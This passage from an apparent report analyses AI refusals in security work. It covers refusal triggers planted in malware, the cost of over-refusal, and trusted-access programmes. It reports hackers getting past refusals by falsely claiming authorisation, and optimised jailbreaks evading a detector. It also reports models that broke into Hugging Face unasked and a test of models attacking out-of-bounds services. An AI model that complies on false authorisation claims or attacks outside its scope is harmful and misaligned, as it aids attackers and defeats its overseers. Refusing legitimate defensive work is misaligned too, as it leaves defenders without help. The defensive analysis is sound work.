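Cohen points out that text written to manipulate an analyst is suspicious in itself. A refusal could therefore be a useful alarm even when it prevents the analysis. The security company Tenable (2026) advertises a product that uses refusals as a "high-fidelity early warning signal". The product monitors prompts from a company's users, which may include more attacks than a stream of ordinary packages does.

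The value of the alarm depends mainly on how often the model refuses harmless files. With m for the share of packages that are malicious, t for the share of those that carry a trigger, w for the share of triggers that work and f for the share of harmless packages that the model refuses, the probability that a refused package is malicious is

P = m · t · w / (m · t · w + (1 − m) · f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 package in 1,000 is malicious, 30% of the malicious ones carry a trigger and 80% of triggers work. Among a million packages, 1,000 are malicious, 300 of these have triggers and the model refuses 240. For simplicity, this count ignores refusals of malware without a working trigger.

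| Harmless packages refused | Number per million packages | Chance that a refusal means malware |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 2% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 32% |

At a 1% false-refusal rate, an analyst would have to open about 43 refused packages to find one malicious one, compared with about three at 0.05%. The 5% row is a rate researchers use to compare detectors. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts. That rate may be tolerable in a comparison, but it would make a refusal almost useless as an alarm in package scanning.

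Even the 2% is about 23 times the original risk of 1 in 1,000. That justifies another automated check, though perhaps not an analyst's time. A team can estimate which row applies by tracking how many usable answers it gets, as Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026) advises. Frichette also recommends an alert when refusals suddenly increase.

A team could reduce false alarms by resending each refused package without its comments and flagging only those the model then answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model answers for 90% of the packages with triggers and 5% of the harmless ones. At the 1% false-refusal rate, the team would flag 216 malicious packages and about 500 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged package is malware rises from 2% to 30%. The team should also resend an unchanged copy, because some refusals disappear when the model runs again. This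 method would miss functional decoys, which remain after the comments are removed.

Harmless files can also contain deliberate triggers, like the test string on Aphyr's site or the protective code that Guzmán Lorenzo and *Acoda* tested. If 1 in 200 harmless packages contained such protective code and it worked 80% of the time, the 32% in the table would fall to about 5%.

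## Defences that loosen the safeguard

A developer can also reduce refusals by making a model's safeguard less strict. The model then refuses fewer defenders, but it also helps more attackers, because both groups send requests about malware and break-ins.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Suppose the developer can choose a strictness s. The expected cost of that choice is

C(s) = A · u(s) · h + D · r(s) · k

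The first term is the harm from misuse that the safeguard lets through. A is the number of requests from attackers, u(s) is the share of these that the model answers, and h is the average harm an answer does. The second term is the harm from defensive work that the safeguard blocks. D is the number of requests from defenders, r(s) is the share that the model refuses, and k is the average harm a refusal does. Lowering s raises u(s) and lowers r(s), so the best setting is the point where loosening the safeguard further would add more harm from misuse than it would prevent from refusals.

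Nobody has reliable numbers for the whole formula. But it helps to show what goes wrong when a developer judges the second term by the average refusal rate. Attackers write some of what defenders submit. If q is the share of defensive requests that contain a trigger, the second term becomes

D · [(1 − q) · r · k + q · r_t · k_t]

where r_t is the refusal rate for requests with a trigger and k_t is the cost of each of those refusals. The following numbers are invented.

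| Defensive requests | Number | Refused | Cost of each refusal | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trigger | 999,800 | 9,998 (1%) | $1 | about $10,000 |
| With a trigger | 200 | 160 (80%) | $5,000 | $800,000 |

The triggers raise the overall refusal rate from 1.00% to 1.02%, which a developer would hardly notice, but they make refusals about 80 times as harmful. A defender usually spends a minute rephrasing a refused request, but a refusal planned by an attacker happens on a malicious file, possibly when the defender most needs an answer.

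Halving the ordinary refusal rate would save only about $5,000 in this example, unless it also stopped the triggers from working. The defender can do more by changing k_t. If the program around the model holds refused files instead of letting them in, the $5,000 falls to the cost of an analyst's time.

Averages also mislead in the first term, because attackers who want a model's help rewrite their requests until one succeeds. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues optimised jailbreaks against HiddenDetect, a detector they had set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught almost none of the jailbreaks. A developer who measures u(s) on ordinary harmful requests will therefore overestimate how much misuse the safeguard stops.

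### Why a claim of authorisation is not enough

The easiest way to help defenders would be to loosen the safeguard for anyone who claims to be authorised. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused the students in their study more often when the students made this claim.

Criminals make the same claim. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes a Cisco Talos study of chat histories and coding sessions that hackers accidentally exposed online. When a model refused, the hackers often persuaded it by saying they had permission. Some said they were taking part in an ethical hacking competition, which is close to what the students could truthfully have said.

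The study covers only hackers careless enough to expose their logs, and Axios gives no success rate. The study's findings are consistent with the student data because the hackers made the claim after a refusal and could keep trying, whereas Campbell and colleagues counted the answer to each prompt.

Bayes' rule shows why the claim is such weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that a user is a defender by

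P(claim | defender) / P(claim | attacker)

If half of defenders say they are authorised and a tenth of attackers do, the claim raises the odds that a requester is a defender fivefold. But the claim is easy to make, so attackers will start making it once they learn that it works. If all attackers make it and still only half of defenders do, the claim halves those odds and counts against a defender who makes it honestly. Evidence of authorisation is useful only if it is harder for attackers to produce than for defenders.

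### Trusted access

*Trusted access* is a programme that gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards. The provider keeps strict safeguards for the public and checks the identity of anyone who wants the looser ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for cybersecurity, and both reorganised them in the second half of 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review |
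| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, security operations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, offensive tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |

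Most of the work in this report belongs in the first tier of each programme. OpenAI's programme grew out of an earlier one, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Under the earlier programme, classifiers refused approved defenders less often when they analysed malware, but the safeguards still blocked requests to steal credentials or deploy malware.

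OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced the two current tiers. It also reports how often four combinations of model and access level completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
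| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

According to OpenAI, Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen requests about cybersecurity. In a test of offensive tasks, the model still completed only 2% of requests without them, so its trained refusals were enough to stop nearly all of this work. OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. The test is weak evidence about malware analysis, where Blue may help much more, and OpenAI has published no comparable figure for that.

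Blue also has less effect on the newest models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that refuse less under Blue, but Astra and the GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A security team with only Blue must choose between a newer model and a more permissive one. Approved customers must also turn Daybreak on before approval has any effect, and it is off by default in Codex.

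Anthropic had two programmes until October. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program covered Opus and Sonnet models. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing helped find more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three tiers, each of which includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Fable, which blocked most of Talos's attempts at log analysis, is not included, so an approved team would have to use one of the other models.

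Similarly, Google gave vetted defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Argon in September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

### Defenders whom trusted access leaves out

Anthropic aims to finish vetting applicants for Defense Access within two days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Claude Code and getting approval a few days after applying. That is slow for a team with an intruder in its network, so a team has to apply before it needs the access.

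Many companies buy a scanner from a security vendor rather than run their own. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing products and refers vendors to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each product, and considers only defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. A company can therefore have approved access for its own analysts while the scanner it buys runs with the standard safeguards.

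Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Hugging Face valued its open-weight model partly because using it kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its own machines. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control.

Some defenders may not qualify for looser safeguards. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these organisations might repurpose the model or pass on its capabilities. Spies often target such customers, so this caution may exclude some of the security firms most likely to encounter text planted to make the AI refuse.

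### What trusted access risks

An attacker who can't pass the identity check can steal the account of someone who has. Talos found signs that some of the hackers in its study were already using compromised business accounts. A stolen account is more useful to an attacker if it belongs to a vetted defender, which explains why OpenAI and Anthropic both attach security conditions. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived API keys for Defense Access, because anyone who copies such a key can use it.

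The model itself can also do damage. Nobody had asked the models that broke into Hugging Face to attack the company. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment".

OpenAI built a test around that incident for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November to a small group of Daybreak Red customers. According to Riley, the test gives the model a difficult task in an environment with poorly protected services that it is not allowed to attack. GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when safety instructions were added.

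The result is promising, but it measures whether a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it. A defending model reads text written by an attacker, who may try to persuade it to misbehave. Riley describes no test of a permissive model against such text. Until there is one, a team has good reason to let a permissive model read malware but not change production systems.

### Weapons safeguards under cyber access

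The refusal triggers found in malware so far use text about weapons. Anthropic states that its trusted access programme for Claude adjusts only the cyber safeguards, and that safeguards for other domains, such as biology, still apply in every tier. A vetted analyst who gives Claude the Hades file therefore faces the same weapons classifier as everyone else.

OpenAI is less explicit. Its help pages say that "other safeguards" continue to apply under Daybreak, without naming weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats cybersecurity as a separate category from biological and chemical risk, and everything OpenAI has published about Daybreak's looser safeguards concerns cybersecurity, so the weapons safeguards probably stay on under Daybreak too. Neither company has published a test of its cyber-access models on files with planted weapons text.

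Trusted access should therefore help most with ordinary over-refusals and with malware-like functions, where the objectionable subject is cybersecurity itself. However, OpenAI warns that an approved user's request may still be blocked or rerouted to a fallback model if it looks offensive or ambiguous. Trusted access may also help with files like the one Cohen tested, if the worm's code rather than the weapons text caused the block. But the programmes loosen safeguards only for cybersecurity, so an attacker can still build a trigger around any other subject.

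Extending the programmes to cover weapons requests would be a poor remedy. Proof that someone works in security doesn't show that they should get help with a pathogen, and the harm from helping the wrong person could be enormous. The analyst doesn't need an answer to the weapons request, so the model can leave it unanswered and carry on with the code.

Analysts very occasionally need to discuss weapons. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of research by the security company SentinelOne, concerns fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that targeted the high-precision calculation programs used to model how nuclear weapons behave. An analyst can't explain what fast16 does without mentioning nuclear weapons, so even a filter that identified the subject perfectly would sometimes remove relevant evidence.

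### Open-weight models as a fallback

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the provider's classifier. The known triggers can then cause a refusal only through the model's own safety training, and they failed to do so in Cohen's test of a local copy of Qwen. The team can also change the model's parameters to weaken its trained refusals. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this without applying for access, including defenders whom the trusted-access programmes turn away.

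Attackers can also use open-weight models, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But this risk comes from publishing the model. A hospital that keeps a copy of an already public model for emergencies gives attackers nothing they didn't have. It is therefore much easier to justify using open-weight models as a fallback than releasing ever more capable ones.

A defender who switches to an open model may get worse analysis. SentinelOne's researchers saw a gap between open and closed models when they asked several to analyse fast16 in eight stages. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight in each of three runs, with human review at important points. GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used, had one run with a $100 budget. It lost 113 functions from its working files, restored them from a backup, and made a decent attempt at the first stage.

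The researchers warn that one run isn't enough to characterise a model. GPT-5.5, a closed model, also never got past the first stage, and GLM-5.2 analysed the logs at Hugging Face well enough. This kind of fallback probably suits log analysis and ordinary malware better than the hardest reverse engineering. An attacker who can force the switch still leaves the defender with a weaker model.

Hugging Face's advice to have such a model vetted and ready is sound, as is applying early for trusted access, because the team needs to know before an incident which tasks the model can do. With a downloaded model, the team also needs to check beforehand for planted refusals.

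### More accurate classifiers

A better classifier could in principle reduce both terms of the cost function. Every user would benefit without being vetted, and attackers would gain nothing as long as the classifier still caught as much misuse. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives, particularly for people writing secure code.

Published error rates for classifiers show some progress. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Manifold Trajectory Kinetics. At each layer of the model, it checks which prompts in a stock of harmless ones are nearest to the prompt being tested, and it flags the prompt if these neighbours change unusually from layer to layer. In tests on the small model Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about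 how shoplifters work.

The 2% is the more interesting number because classifiers usually make their mistakes on dangerous-sounding prompts. It still isn't the rate a defender would see under attack, since the prompts came from OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark, and nobody had written them to trip this detector. The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked, and it still caught 85% of their jailbreaks on another small model. But those attackers were trying to avoid being flagged, while an attacker who plants a trigger wants the detector to flag it.

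The method could even have trouble with malware, because it learns what is normal from everyday requests, and a file of obfuscated code with a passage about weapons at the top resembles none of them.

Making a classifier better at recognising weapons text may not help at all. GuardBreaker's comment really is a request for guidance on a nuclear weapon, so a classifier that flags it has identified its content correctly. The classifier mistakes the comment's role, because the user isn't asking the model to answer it. To avoid the refusal, the classifier would have to predict what the model is about to do with the text. A classifier that examined only the output could let the model explain the code and still block any weapons instructions. But in Cohen's test the guardrail replaced answers that had already begun, so access to the output doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work this way.

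### Training the model to refuse less

A developer can also train a model against over-refusal with examples of legitimate requests that sound dangerous, paired with good answers. OpenAI's cyber models take this approach furthest. After researchers complained of persistent refusals, the completion rate on advanced requests rose from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber to 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why it restricts these models to vetted users. The example is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses the request even with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber begins to help. Someone authorised to test a company's laptops could use such a tool, but so could a thief, because stolen cookies can give access to the victim's accounts.

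This training can also lower the quality of the work. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

Training a model to refuse fewer cyber requests would probably reduce refusals of code that imitates malware. It wouldn't affect a separate classifier, and it might not change how the model responds to text about weapons. For weapons text planted in a file, the developer could better use narrower training, in which the model sees many files containing planted requests and is rewarded for analysing each file without answering them.

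The misuse risk should be small, because the model never learns to answer the prohibited request. Someone might still disguise a weapons question as a file and ask the model to explain it, so the training would also have to cover that case. Some newer models may already have learned this behaviour, since MutedRAG had little success against GPT-5.2. Everyone who uses the model would benefit, including customers of a vendor's scanner built on it.

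### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model knows less about it and has less need to refuse. This is attractive for open-weight models, because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals more easily than they can supply missing knowledge. The effect could be small for cyberattacks, because a model may get much of the skill from general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove.

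Removing cyberattack material from a model's training data also has a drawback for defenders. They need a model that can recognise exploits, and some of the removed material would probably have taught it to do so.

A security team loses almost nothing if its model knows little about pathogens or warheads, so a developer could remove that knowledge and loosen the safeguard on the subject. Planted weapons text would then be less likely to trigger a refusal. Removing the knowledge would not fully prevent misuse, since a user could supply the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it. The model would also keep refusing if the developer left its refusal training unchanged.

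### The dispute over how strict safeguards should be

By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Cisco Talos, among the sharpest critics, argues in its newsletter that providers who set the safeguards for everyone may be helping attackers. It says each security team should set its own limits for the threats it faces, and should be able to suspend particular safeguards with approval from someone in authority. Cisco Talos says it does not oppose guardrails but wants them inside the customer's own software.

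In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, goes further and argues for putting less effort into making models safe and more into making people use them responsibly. He compares a language model to a hammer, whose effect depends mostly on the person using it. He also accuses closed-model companies of stoking fear to get favourable regulation, though his letter gives little evidence of their motives.

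Ng treats the Hugging Face incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident also supports the argument for safeguards to some extent, because the intruder was a set of models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced.

Developers keep safeguards strict mainly because cyber skills are dual-use. Anthropic says its public models "block most cyber work" to limit what malicious users can do. Riley reports that vetted users of GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities in an early research campaign, all rated high severity by Mozilla. A criminal with the same model could have found some of them first.

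OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced offensive AI becomes widely available. Restricting closed models can extend that time only until open-weight models catch up, and the extra time is most useful if the people who fix vulnerabilities can use the closed models in the meantime.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Ng writes that open-weight models have almost caught up. If so, strict safeguards on closed models deny attackers very little, but a refused defender also loses very little by switching to an open model. A smaller gap therefore weakens both the developers' case for strictness and Ng's complaint about the harm to defenders, while a larger gap strengthens both.

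The reasons for strictness are also much stronger for finding new vulnerabilities and writing exploits than for reading logs after a break-in, where the model mostly explains what has already happened. Accordingly, both companies' programmes put malware analysis and incident response in their easiest tier to join. A critic could reasonably ask why such analysis needs vetting at all, but presumably it does because it is dual-use too.

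Talos has objected in its newsletter to refusals that hold up defenders, but Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at the company, also told Axios he had hoped for "a little bit more protection" against the hackers' requests. He added that models are in a difficult position because they also have to support people who do vulnerability research for a living.

Almost all of this dispute concerns cyber safeguards. The weapons text in Hades and GuardBreaker depends on a different safeguard. Even Ng would keep that one, since he accepts that models should refuse to give detailed directions for harming others. Those triggers might therefore still work even if the critics won the argument about cybersecurity.
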